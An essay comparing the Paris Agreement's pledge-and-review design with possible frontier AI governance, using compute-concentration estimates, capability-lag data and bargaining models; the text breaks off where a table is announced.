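# Whether universal pledges suit frontier AI, which only a few states can build

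## How pledge-and-review works and why it was built for every state

Pledge-and-review is a treaty method in which each state sets its own commitment, reports on it and renews it on a common schedule, with no penalty for missing it. Its best-known use is the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, a treaty for nearly two hundred states, all of which emit greenhouse gases. Some diplomats and scholars want to govern artificial intelligence in a similar way, but only a handful of firms, almost all in the United States and China, can build the most capable systems. It is unclear what pledges from every state would achieve when so few states have anything to restrain.

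### From Geneva to Paris

Many governments at first hoped to cap greenhouse gases the way the Montreal Protocol, adopted in 1987, caps each country's production and consumption of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. *A Tale of Two Architectures* (Bodansky 2011) traces the split that followed. Western European governments wanted numerical targets with deadlines, but the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union were sceptical.

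Japan proposed pledge-and-review as a way around the deadlock in June 1991, at negotiations in Geneva. The archive of the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) lists the Japanese paper under *Set of informal papers provided by delegations* (1991). According to an older account quoted in *June 23, 1991* (2025), a post on the climate-history blog All Our Yesterdays, states would sign a convention without commitments, pledge whatever targets they could manage, and review them at intervals. The blogger thinks the method was always going to fail and that people knew this in 1991.

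The 1992 convention combined elements from both camps. Every party accepted a legal duty to develop national climate policies and report on them, which Bodansky describes as a version of pledge-and-review. Developed countries also accepted a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. In 1995 the parties judged that aim inadequate and turned to the Montreal model. The resulting Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave each developed country a negotiated, legally binding limit for 2008 to 2012. The limit was 8 per cent below 1990 levels for members of the European Union, 6 per cent below for Japan and 8 per cent above for Australia. Developing countries, including China, took on no limits, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

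Pledge-and-review came back in December 2009, in the closing hours of the Copenhagen conference. The leaders of more than twenty-five countries wrote a short political accord under which each government would register a target it chose itself. A few governments, led by Sudan, Venezuela and Bolivia, objected, so the full conference only took note of the text, in the decision that opens the UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Accord* (2009). A year later, in Cancún, the conference brought the pledges into the UN process over Bolivia's lone objection. More than 90 countries, including all the major economies, eventually filed quantified pledges, according to *Evolution of the International Climate Effort* (Bodansky and Diringer, 2014).

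The Paris negotiators kept self-set pledges but put them in a treaty. In 2013 they had chosen the word "contributions" over "commitments", which left open whether the pledges would bind. More than 180 states had submitted one by the time the Paris conference began. Bodansky (2021), in *Paris Agreement*, an introductory note for the UN's library of international law, calls the outcome a middle ground. Governments choose the substance of their pledges, as they did at Copenhagen, but within a binding treaty, as at Kyoto, and under detailed common rules for accounting and reporting that the Copenhagen Accord lacked.

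### The Paris cycle

Each party starts by writing its nationally determined contribution, or NDC, its own plan for limiting emissions. Article 4 of the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* obliges the party to prepare the NDC, to submit it with enough information for others to understand it, and to pursue domestic measures "with the aim of achieving" it. The article does not oblige the party to succeed. Most of the design rests on making the procedure binding but not the content. A government therefore breaks no rule if it files a weak target, or if it tries to meet an ambitious one and falls short.

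Each party must file a new NDC every five years and may strengthen its current one at any time. Under the treaty, each new NDC "will represent a progression" beyond the last and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition". The drafters usually wrote "shall" when they wanted to create a duty, so Bodansky classes this "will" clause as an expectation. The treaty also names no body to rule on whether a new pledge is stronger than the old one.

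Between pledges, each party submits a report every two years with an inventory of its emissions and the information others need to track its progress, though the poorest countries and small island states may choose their own timing. Technical experts check the report against the common rules and point out where the party could improve, and other governments then conduct a peer review. Article 13 requires all of this to be "non-intrusive, non-punitive". Since the target has no legal force, the treaty can pressure a party mainly by making its performance public.

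The global stocktake, first held in 2023 and repeated every five years, compares the parties' collective progress with the agreed goal of holding warming well below 2°C and pursuing efforts to stop at 1.5°C. It does not grade individual countries. Governments are supposed to use the findings when they write their next NDCs, which begin a new round. In *10 Years of the Paris Agreement* (2025), the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions (C2ES), an American think tank, treats 2025 as the end of the first full round. It notes that projected warming for the end of the century has fallen since 2015 but remains well above the goal.

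A twelve-member compliance committee deals with parties that fall behind on their filings. The treaty requires it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". It can open a case on its own initiative when a party fails to file an NDC or a mandatory report. In 2025 it opened 208 cases, after an overwhelming majority of parties had missed the deadline for new NDCs and many had missed the deadline for their first reports. The committee sent letters and reminders, allowed extra time and offered consultations, according to the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026). By July 2026, 149 parties had filed new NDCs and 45 had not. The UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft dated 16 November from consultations held by the presidency of that year's climate conference, reports that 163 had filed by 9 November. It is hard to say how much the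 letters contributed to this, because some of the late governments would surely have filed anyway.

A party can easily leave the Paris Agreement by giving notice any time after its first three years, and its exit takes effect one year later. The United States, which had rejoined in 2021, gave notice on 27 January 2025 and left on 27 January 2026 (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2025). The Council on Foreign Relations' *United States Exits Paris Agreement* lists Iran, Libya and Yemen as the only other countries outside the agreement, and the UNFCCC's overview, *The Paris Agreement*, counts 194 remaining parties. The United States has since given notice that it will also leave the parent convention, with effect from 27 February 2027 (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2026). Only members of the convention can join the Paris Agreement, so a later administration that wanted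 to return would have to rejoin both.

Under Article 21, the Paris Agreement could take effect only after at least 55 parties, together accounting for at least 55 per cent of global emissions, had joined. This meant that neither 55 small emitters nor a few large ones could bring it into force by themselves. Governments met both conditions in under a year, and the agreement took effect on 4 November 2016.

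### Why the design sought everyone

A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted. A problem's aggregation rule is the way individual efforts combine into a common result, and for climate change that rule is a sum. Every state's cut helps a little, but no single state's cut is enough, and rising emissions in one country can cancel cuts in another.

Strictly, though, the fact that emissions add up is only a reason to include the large emitters. Bodansky applies the standard collective-action argument, that no state has much reason to pay for cuts unless others do the same, to "all of the world's major emitters", a far shorter list than 194. The rest of the explanation for including every state is what happened to Kyoto and how governments think about climate policy at home.

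Kyoto's limits covered too small a share of global emissions, and that share shrank in the second round. The states that accepted targets for 2008 to 2012 produced about a quarter of global emissions. Those that accepted targets for the second round, which ran to 2020, produced 14 per cent, according to Bodansky and Diringer. The United States, which produced roughly another quarter, had stayed out. China had overtaken it as the largest emitter and had no target. Japan and Russia declined the second round. Kyoto was the only climate treaty with an enforcement branch, yet Canada withdrew from it altogether rather than face the consequences of missing its limit.

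Simple arithmetic shows why coverage mattered so much to negotiators. If countries with a quarter of global emissions cut theirs by 8 per cent and nothing else changes, the world total falls by 2 per cent. An agreement that covered every country would achieve the same with an average cut of 2 per cent. Wide coverage can therefore make up for a lack of depth, but only up to a point. Depth is how far a commitment makes a party do something it would not have done anyway, so pledges with no depth produce no extra cuts, however many states make them. As a general rule, according to Bodansky (2012) in *The Durban Platform*, a serious weakness in stringency, participation or compliance undermines an agreement, however strong it is in the other two.

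Partial coverage can also undermine emissions cuts through what climate economists call carbon leakage. If one country makes its steel producers pay for their emissions and its neighbour does not, some production and its emissions move next door. Global emissions then fall by less than the first country's do, and that country's steelmakers gain a strong argument against the policy. Leakage gives negotiators a reason to include even minor emitters, since factories may later move there. But including a state prevents leakage only if its target constrains its emissions, because a state with a weak pledge can take in relocated factories and still comply.

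Letting states set their own targets made wide membership possible, because a government could base its pledge on existing plans and commit to little beyond them. Climate policy affects energy, transport, farming and land use, and Bodansky argues that many governments saw it mainly as a domestic question and would not let international negotiators settle it. The theory of collective action predicts that states will offer more when others reciprocate, but he found little sign of this. The European Union promised to raise its cut for 2020 from 20 to 30 per cent as part of a global deal, but hardly anyone else made such an offer, and the large developing countries seemed to prefer no agreement to one that imposed limits on them.

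Pledge-and-review requires little of states, which explains both its full membership and the chief complaint against it. Bodansky and Diringer found the Copenhagen pledges hard to compare and, taken together, well short of what a 2°C limit required. Defenders of the Paris design answer that the first pledge is only a starting point. Because warming depends on emissions accumulated over decades, a weak agreement that gets stronger can do more than a strict one that loses its members. Bodansky writes that a regime can begin broad and shallow and deepen over time, or begin narrow and strict and then widen. Paris took the broad route, so its success depends on whether states deepen their pledges when they renew them every five years.

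### What a Paris-style pledge on AI would look like

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, and a frontier developer is a firm or state project able to train one. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, using very large amounts of data. It requires compute, the processing power of specialised chips in data centres. Analysts often measure compute in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Many frontier developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. When a developer instead publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight. Anyone with enough hardware can then download it, run it and alter it, including its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it.

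The Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* credits the freedom to choose national targets with drawing countries into the Paris Agreement, but warns that states may promise too little when they expect no consequences. It also doubts that China and the United States are as willing to regulate themselves on AI as on climate. It still favours a wide agreement, mainly because this would signal that diplomacy remains possible.

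Suppose Country A, home to several frontier developers, pledges that every developer on its territory will test any model trained with more than a stated amount of compute before releasing it. The tests would check whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

The pledge goes into a public registry. Two years later, Country A reports how many models crossed the threshold, which tests the developers ran and what they did about bad results. Outside experts check that the report is complete and other governments discuss it, but under a "non-intrusive" rule, nobody from abroad can examine a model. The stocktake would be harder to adapt to AI. Scientists can add up national emissions and compare the total with a temperature limit, but safety tests have no common unit, so reviewers would have to judge whether the pledges as a whole leave dangerous gaps.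 One such gap could be that a developer uses a powerful model internally for months before the release that triggers the test.

After five years, Country A renews its pledge. Progression might mean a lower compute threshold, outside testers, or tests before internal use as well as before release. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, so a threshold fixed for five years would miss more of the models that matter each year. Country A could tighten its pledge early, as the Paris rules allow, but nothing would compel it to. If one of its developers released an untested model, the compliance committee could not open a case as long as Country A had filed its pledge and reports on time.

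Country B, which has no frontier developer, copies Country A's pledge word for word. It complies fully from the first day without having to change anything, and the pledge has no effect. This doesn't really happen under the climate treaty, because even a very small state has some emissions to cut. Country B could make a more substantive pledge, such as one on what foreign firms may train in its data centres or which untested models its public agencies may buy, but pledge-and-review leaves that choice to Country B.

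The entry-into-force threshold would also need rethinking. Fifty-five states in Country B's position might ratify quickly, but the drafters would have to decide what the 55 per cent condition should measure instead of emissions. If they chose compute, one or two states might delay the treaty indefinitely. If they dropped the condition, the treaty could enter into force without covering a single frontier developer.

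## How concentrated frontier AI is, compared with greenhouse gas emissions

Compute is the closest equivalent in AI to tonnes of carbon dioxide, because every frontier developer needs a great deal of it and analysts can estimate how much each country has. The comparison is imperfect because most compute is not used for frontier models, and a developer with fewer chips can partly compensate with better methods.

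### Compute by country

Most public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chips, data centres and models. In May 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI cluster performance and China had 15 per cent. Germany, Japan and France, which used to rank high in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal shares.

These shares are calculated only from the machines in the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and the missing machines may well be disproportionately Chinese. The Federal Reserve (2026), which charted Epoch AI's data up to July 2025, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and information about China's computing infrastructure is scarce.

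A newer estimate, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is based on customs records and China's own chip production. By this estimate, 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The American share may still be rising. A Taiwanese news article on the release, 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, puts it at 78 per cent for the first half of 2026, but this is weaker evidence because the article is second-hand and wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington. The article also gives China 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, which is higher than its share of computing power because China depends more on less powerful chips.

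China's share is smaller still when measured by ownership. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies. This figure excludes smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. The world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents, so Chinese companies' recorded holdings were slightly over 1 million. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in another 660,000 by then, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the middle figure raises China's share to between 8 and 9 per cent, so smuggling alone could explain most of the difference between 5 and 10 per cent.

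China looks stronger when analysts count electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts data-centre capacity at the end of 2026 at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China, or roughly 50 and 22 per cent of the world total. But these totals include data centres that do no AI work, and a gigawatt in China usually powers less efficient chips. The Chinese total is also uncertain, as Everlyn and colleagues found that published estimates of it differed by a factor of fifteen.

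The closest equivalent to emissions would be the compute that developers use to train frontier models. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg adds up the estimated training compute of the models in an Epoch AI database and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it.

### The same count for emissions

Economists and political scientists often summarise concentration as an effective number of actors. They square each actor's share, add up the squares and divide 1 by the result. Ten equal actors give 10, while one actor with almost everything gives a number just above 1. For compute at 75 and 15 per cent:

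0.75² + 0.15² = 0.585, and 1 ÷ 0.585 ≈ 1.7

How the other 10 per cent is divided hardly affects the result, which rounds to 1.7 even if a single state holds all of it. The newer shares of 72 and 10 per cent give 1.8 or 1.9, depending on how the rest is divided.

According to the European Commission's EDGAR database, China produced about 29 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions in 2024, the United States 11 per cent, India 8 per cent and Russia 5 per cent, excluding land use and forestry. No other state emits much more than 2.5 per cent. The squares of the four largest shares sum to 0.105, and the other states together can add at most about 0.012. The effective number of emitters is therefore between 8.5 and 9.5, roughly five times the number for compute.

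| Measure | United States | China | Everyone else | Effective number of states | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known AI clusters by location, May 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% | 1.7 | Epoch AI |
| AI compute by location, since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | 1.8–1.9 | Epoch AI |
| All data-centre power, end of 2026 | 50% | 22% | 28% | 3.0–3.3 | Everlyn and colleagues |
| Greenhouse gas emissions, 2024 | 11% | 29% | 60% | 8.5–9.5 | EDGAR |

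The contrast is sharper when we count the states needed to cover 90 per cent of the total. On the 2025 figures, the United States and China together hold 90 per cent of compute. On the newer figures they hold 82 per cent, so reaching 90 per cent takes at least one more state and probably several. The four largest emitters account for only 53 per cent of emissions. Even if each state after them emitted 2.5 per cent, reaching 90 per cent would take fifteen more. Most emit far less than that, so the real number is several dozen.

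But emissions are concentrated too. Four states produce more than half of them, and the effective number of emitters is nine, far below 194. On this measure, climate and AI differ in degree. Climate differs mainly in how much the smaller emitters contribute. States outside the top four produce nearly half of all emissions, while states other than the United States and China hold between a tenth and a fifth of compute and do almost none of the frontier training.

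If an AI treaty kept the Paris Agreement's 55 per cent condition but measured it in compute instead of emissions, the United States could meet it alone, and the other states could not meet it without the United States. No state has that position on climate. Without China, the largest emitter, the remaining states would still account for 71 per cent of emissions, enough to meet the condition.

### Compute by firm

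Firms train frontier AI models, although states sign the treaties. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored a record 174 on an index that combines many capability tests, compared with 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If "frontier developer" means a firm that can set such records, there are about three, all American. Including every developer within about six months of the best public model probably brings the total closer to ten, adding Amazon and Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Either way, the firms come from one or two countries.

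Each developer's compute is harder to estimate than each country's, because most developers rent the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) covers the five developers that probably have the most compute. OpenAI disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI converted into chips. Most of xAI's total comes from two data centres in Tennessee, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta's frontier laboratory are little more than informed guesses, because Google and Meta also use chips for advertising, search and, in Google's case, cloud customers.

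| Developer | Estimated compute, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Share of about 16 million in operation |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | just under 2 million | 12% |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 11% |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | 6% |
| Meta's frontier laboratory | about 1 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | 4% |

The five together had about 40 per cent of the compute in operation. The rest went to smaller developers, to running open-weight models and to other kinds of AI, such as the recommender systems that choose what people see on social media. Among the five alone, the effective number is a little over four. So the United States dominates among states, but it contains several rival developers of similar size. An American pledge would restrain them only as far as the US government was willing to regulate them all.

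Fewer companies own the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic buy nearly all their computing from companies like these. Epoch AI counts a rented chip under the cloud company that owns it, so the same chip can count towards Amazon in one table and Anthropic in another.

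Anthropic and OpenAI together had 15 to 20 per cent of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025, and their share may soon be much larger. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two firms start with 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's compute triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 per cent within five. Epoch AI calls this illustration naive, and such growth would require enormous spending, but both firms were growing faster than the industry in 2025.

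### Why China's best models are closer than its compute

Chinese models are not far behind American ones, even though China has much less compute. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) compares scores from Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that the American model would win about 56 per cent of direct comparisons. Voters on ordinary questions may not notice differences that matter in long or difficult tasks, so the real gap is probably wider, but nowhere near the seven-to-one gap in compute.

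A country's share of the world's compute is a poor guide to what a single developer there can do. China's ten per cent of 20 million H100-equivalents is 2 million, more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025, though China does not put all of them into one developer. A country with a modest share can train a very capable model if one firm gets enough of it. Chinese firms can also rent chips abroad, and a developer that follows others can usually reach the same capability with less compute than the leader needed.

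Compute is a reasonable guide to who will reach a new capability first, because the leaders need large numbers of chips for experiments as well as for the final training. Who will have the capability a few months later depends on the capability lag, the time a developer or country needs to reach what the leader can already do.

### How quickly others catch up

The lag is easiest to measure for open-weight models, since anyone can test them. For each major open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a public closed model had first matched its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

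The 93-day gap includes the time since Kimi's release. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day every day until another open-weight model beats its score. The lag at release has not followed a steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Ergo 175. All these figures compare publicly available models. Raschka notes that the leading laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, in which case the lag behind their best unreleased models is longer.

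Other methods give longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. That length had been doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means that closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models could (2 to the power of 4.4 ÷ 5.5). Mozilla found that the length doubled faster for open models, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but Raschka's uneven series of releases is a good reason not to expect that.

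In cybersecurity the lag is longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, scores as well as closed models did six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 is still capable enough to be dangerous. In an offline test reported by Bogaart and colleagues, it attacked six recent versions of the Firefox browser by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. Without human help, and for about $1,000 per version, it built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer. The researchers could not get it to do the same to Chrome.

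Open-weight models widen access to AI a great deal, because a state can use a model whose weights are public without being able to train one like it. But they do not produce many more states that can train a frontier model, and the wider access depends on a few firms continuing to publish. If Moonshot AI stopped releasing its weights, everyone who relied on them would fall further behind, though Moonshot itself would not.

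### Whether the concentration will last

China's hardware seems unlikely to catch up in the next couple of years. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They estimated its power from the cooling equipment on the buildings, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate its computing capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. The plausible range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of it is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. They also searched China's main data-centre regions and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

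Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. That is growth of about 75 per cent in a little over a year, while the AI compute added worldwide each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Chip supply is the main obstacle, because Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Money may be another, since China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

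One reported project suggests otherwise. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) reports that Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt site that uses only Chinese chips and has switched part of it on. At Horinger's ratio of compute to power, a full gigawatt would provide about 480,000 H100-equivalents, six times as much as Horinger and over two-fifths of Colossus 2. That would equal about 70 per cent of the computing power of all the Ascend 910C chips, Huawei's main AI chip, that Cottier and Bye count as sold by the end of March 2026. The building may well exist, but Z.ai seems unlikely to have filled it with chips by July.

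### Plans in other countries

Several other states want large clusters of their own. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had recorded plans for two one-gigawatt campuses, one in France for 2028, to be used by the French developer Mistral, and one in India for 2027, owned by Reliance Industries. South Korea planned three gigawatts by 2028. Saudi Arabia had several projects, and the United Arab Emirates planned a campus that would grow to five gigawatts by 2030. Epoch AI rated these plans as likely, but it estimated most of their computing power from announced electricity figures, so the numbers are rough.

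If every planned project went ahead, a noticeably smaller share of compute would be located in the United States, but there would not necessarily be more frontier developers. The Emirati firm G42 is to build the campus in Abu Dhabi and run it with American companies, and OpenAI is the listed user of part of it. A host government may gain some influence over what happens in its data centres, but it does not gain a team that can train a frontier model. Some states are trying to build that ability separately. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and, as Mozilla reports, released the weights, data and code. This gives the Swiss a model they fully control, which is a different aim from matching the leading developers.

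The cost of joining the leaders is also rising. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that, if past trends continue, the largest AI supercomputer in 2030 will need two million chips, nine gigawatts of power and $200 billion of hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the planned French campus will have the computing power of about 1.3 million H100 chips. That would be very large by today's standards, but even if the campus opens on time in 2028, it would have less compute than OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

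## The case for pledges open to every state

Supporters of a universal agreement start from the fact that AI affects far more states than build it. The fullest official statement of their view is the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The Secretary-General convened this body in October 2023, with 39 members from 33 countries serving in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*.

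The advisory body looked at seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and the declaration from the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in its group for Western Europe and similar countries.

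The list of full participants is short largely because of which initiatives were counted. One of the seven was a statement by G7 ministers, so no country outside the G7 could have joined them all. The figure of 118 countries that joined none is more informative, but it leaves out the UN's own work, such as the two resolutions on AI that the General Assembly adopted in 2024. It is also out of date. In February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration (The National, 2026), though the text is non-binding (Fortune, 2026). Only 75 UN members had joined any of the seven earlier initiatives, so at least eleven of the 118 must have endorsed the declaration.

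### A claim to a voice

A dangerous AI system can hurt people in countries that had no part in building it. According to a UN press release quoted by IISD, a think tank that follows UN negotiations, the effects of AI "risk being imposed on most people without their having any say". In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) argues against a proposal by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that a coalition of democracies coordinate the rules for AI. Ryan's objection is that a biological weapon designed with the help of a frontier model would threaten people whatever their government's alliances. Countries with overstretched hospitals and weak cyber defences are among the most exposed, and he wants them to have a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting.

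This is a good argument for a seat at the negotiations but a weaker one for pledge-and-review, because Kenya could comment on the American pledge but could not change it. Kenya would have real influence only over the common rules, such as which models count as frontier models and what a national report must contain. Ryan himself asks for much more than pledges. He wants the General Assembly to start work on verification, and a body with legitimacy beyond any single coalition to have the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems.

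Ryan and the advisory body also think that excluding states makes rules less effective, partly because states cooperate more readily with rules they helped to write. That is plausible for rules that many states must apply. But mainly the United States and China would have to apply a limit on frontier training, and both would be part of the negotiations anyway.

Including more states may also change what negotiators discuss. The advisory body lists access to compute, training data and the use of AI in armed conflict among the concerns existing initiatives neglect. Secure and trusted AI is one of seven themes in the New Delhi Declaration. Poorer countries have good reasons for these priorities, but the more time negotiators spend on access, the less they have to discuss testing frontier models.

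### Joining before it matters

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI also argues that AI will spread, and that no group of states will be able to control it for long. If governments ever agree on red lines for AI, comparable to the ban on human cloning, the body thinks they will need global support to enforce them. It adds in a footnote that any given system gets cheaper over time, while the most advanced systems, "arguably the most important to control", get more expensive.

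Many countries will soon be able to use AI capabilities that only the leading countries have now, but few will train a frontier model. A ban on a dangerous use of AI would therefore need support almost everywhere. A limit on the largest training runs would not need such broad support, at least for the next few years.

The list of important states can change, as it did when China, which had no Kyoto target, became the largest emitter. Ryan makes a similar point about nuclear weapons, for which governments built broad institutions only after the danger had arrived. A pledge should also be easier to obtain from a government before it has a frontier developer lobbying against it. This argument is strongest for countries such as France, India and the United Arab Emirates, which have no leading developer but plan very large data centres.

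Early members might still leave once membership became a burden, as Canada left the Kyoto Protocol. If a government signs before it has any frontier AI to restrain, its signature is weak evidence of what it will do when it has a national champion to protect. But early membership would leave behind officials who know how to file reports and a public record of what the country's data centres are for. Other governments could then notice a new frontier developer emerging, and they would have a forum in which to ask for a stronger pledge.

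### Starting before the rivals agree

A practical advantage of self-set pledges is that states don't have to agree on a common rule first. The United States could pledge one kind of test and China another. Developing countries could avoid limits that might stop them from catching up with larger economies, a fear the Harvard International Review reports.

Ana Palacio, a former foreign minister of Spain, argues for a broad AI agreement in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, published in Pearls and Irritations. She admires the Paris Agreement's mix of voluntary commitments, regular updates and broad participation, and she wants frontier countries, middle powers and developing economies all to have a voice. Her agreement would include common definitions of frontier models, thresholds for closer scrutiny, mandatory incident reports, protection for model weights and independent tests of dangerous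 systems. She would also borrow verification from nuclear non-proliferation treaties and add political bodies able to impose consequences on governments that ignore their commitments.

These additions make the proposal stronger, but they also remove much of the advantage of starting early. Rivals would have to negotiate common thresholds and penalties before the agreement could begin, a step that self-set pledges were supposed to let them postpone. In the UN advisory body's consultations, respondents said that treaty obligations would have to come before any system for monitoring and enforcement, and that nobody had yet made the case for such a system.

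Other supporters of wide agreements also want more than pledges. *Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons from the Paris Agreement* starts from the finding that imposed goals do not widen participation, while complete freedom to set goals does not produce results. It proposes voluntary commitments with peer accountability, phased in and divided by domain. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, study a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and leaves the details to later protocols. They think a wide scope will work only if combined with specific obligations on issues where states already converge.

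Brookings, an American think tank, published an argument that it is too early to consolidate international AI governance and that the current decentralised efforts are beneficial. This argument counts more heavily against a central UN agency than against pledges that each state sets for itself, because such pledges leave most decisions with national governments.

### Whether voters give pledges force

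Supporters of pledges without penalties rely on publicity, partly in the hope that voters will compare their government's promise with its record and vote accordingly. *Pledge-and-Review, Domestic Politics, and Global Public Goods Provision* (Melnick, 2025) models this process mathematically and reaches a discouraging result.

In the model, a leader is either honest, with the same preferences as the typical voter, or captured by an interest group that makes action less attractive to the leader. Voters cannot tell which. The leader sends a pledge to an international organisation, which publishes a report on it. The leader then decides how much effort to make. Voters see the report and a rough measure of the effort, and decide whether to keep the leader in office.

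An ambitious pledge would help a leader win re-election if only honest leaders made one. But leaders lose nothing by making a pledge, so captured leaders make ambitious ones too. In equilibrium, where no player gains by acting differently, both kinds of leader make ambitious pledges equally often. Voters therefore learn nothing from the pledges, and leaders make no more effort than they would without the agreement.

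Melnick had climate policy in mind, but a leader who depends on support from AI companies could also promise safety tests as readily as anyone else. The result assumes that leaders give up nothing by pledging. If a government had to name and fund a testing agency before filing its pledge, copying would cost money. Voters in the model also respond to what they can see of a leader's actual effort, and both kinds of leader do more than they would like in order to look honest. For AI, this suggests that reports on what developers did would matter more than the pledges. However, Melnick finds that effort is highest when voters see results with moderate precision, so more information does not always help.

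### Harstad's bargaining model

*A theory of pledge-and-review bargaining* (Harstad, 2022) uses a formal model to explain why self-set pledges are small but still attract many members. In talks like those at Kyoto, a government could offer to do more if others did too. The model excludes such trades. Each party proposes only its own contribution, at the same time as the others, and then everyone must approve the whole set. If anyone refuses, the parties start again after a delay.

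If every party knows how much the others dislike delay, each can pledge slightly less than the others expect from the next round, because the others would rather accept a little less than wait. When everyone reasons this way, contributions can fall to what each party would have done alone. They rise above that level when parties are unsure how patient the others are, since a low pledge might then cause the deal to fail.

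Harstad expresses the outcome as a weight, w, which each party places on every other party's interests relative to its own. Joint bargaining gives a w of 1. Self-set pledges give a lower w, under reasonable conditions below ½. Harstad (2020), in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, a paper that appeared in its final form in 2023, applies this to climate treaties. If n identical states take part, each contributes

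x = w(n − 1)α/β

beyond what it would have done anyway. Here α is a state's benefit from one unit of another state's contribution, and β sets how steeply the cost of contributing rises. For a fixed membership, a lower w means smaller contributions and leaves every member worse off.

But a lower w also makes membership cheaper. When a state joins, the other members take its interests into account and contribute a little more. The state stays if this extra benefit is worth at least as much as its own contribution costs, which is true as long as

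n ≤ 1 + 2/w

At most three states join under joint bargaining, but nine join when w is ¼. Each member contributes 2α/β in both cases, so nine members contribute three times as much in total as three. A w of about 1/97 would produce 195 members, as many as the Paris Agreement has.

Self-set pledges lose their advantage when only a few states matter. Harstad allows for a maximum membership, which could be the number of countries "that are of significance". If there are only two or three such countries, joint bargaining already brings them all in, and self-set pledges only reduce how much each one contributes. The table shows the results of his formulas, with contributions in units of α/β.

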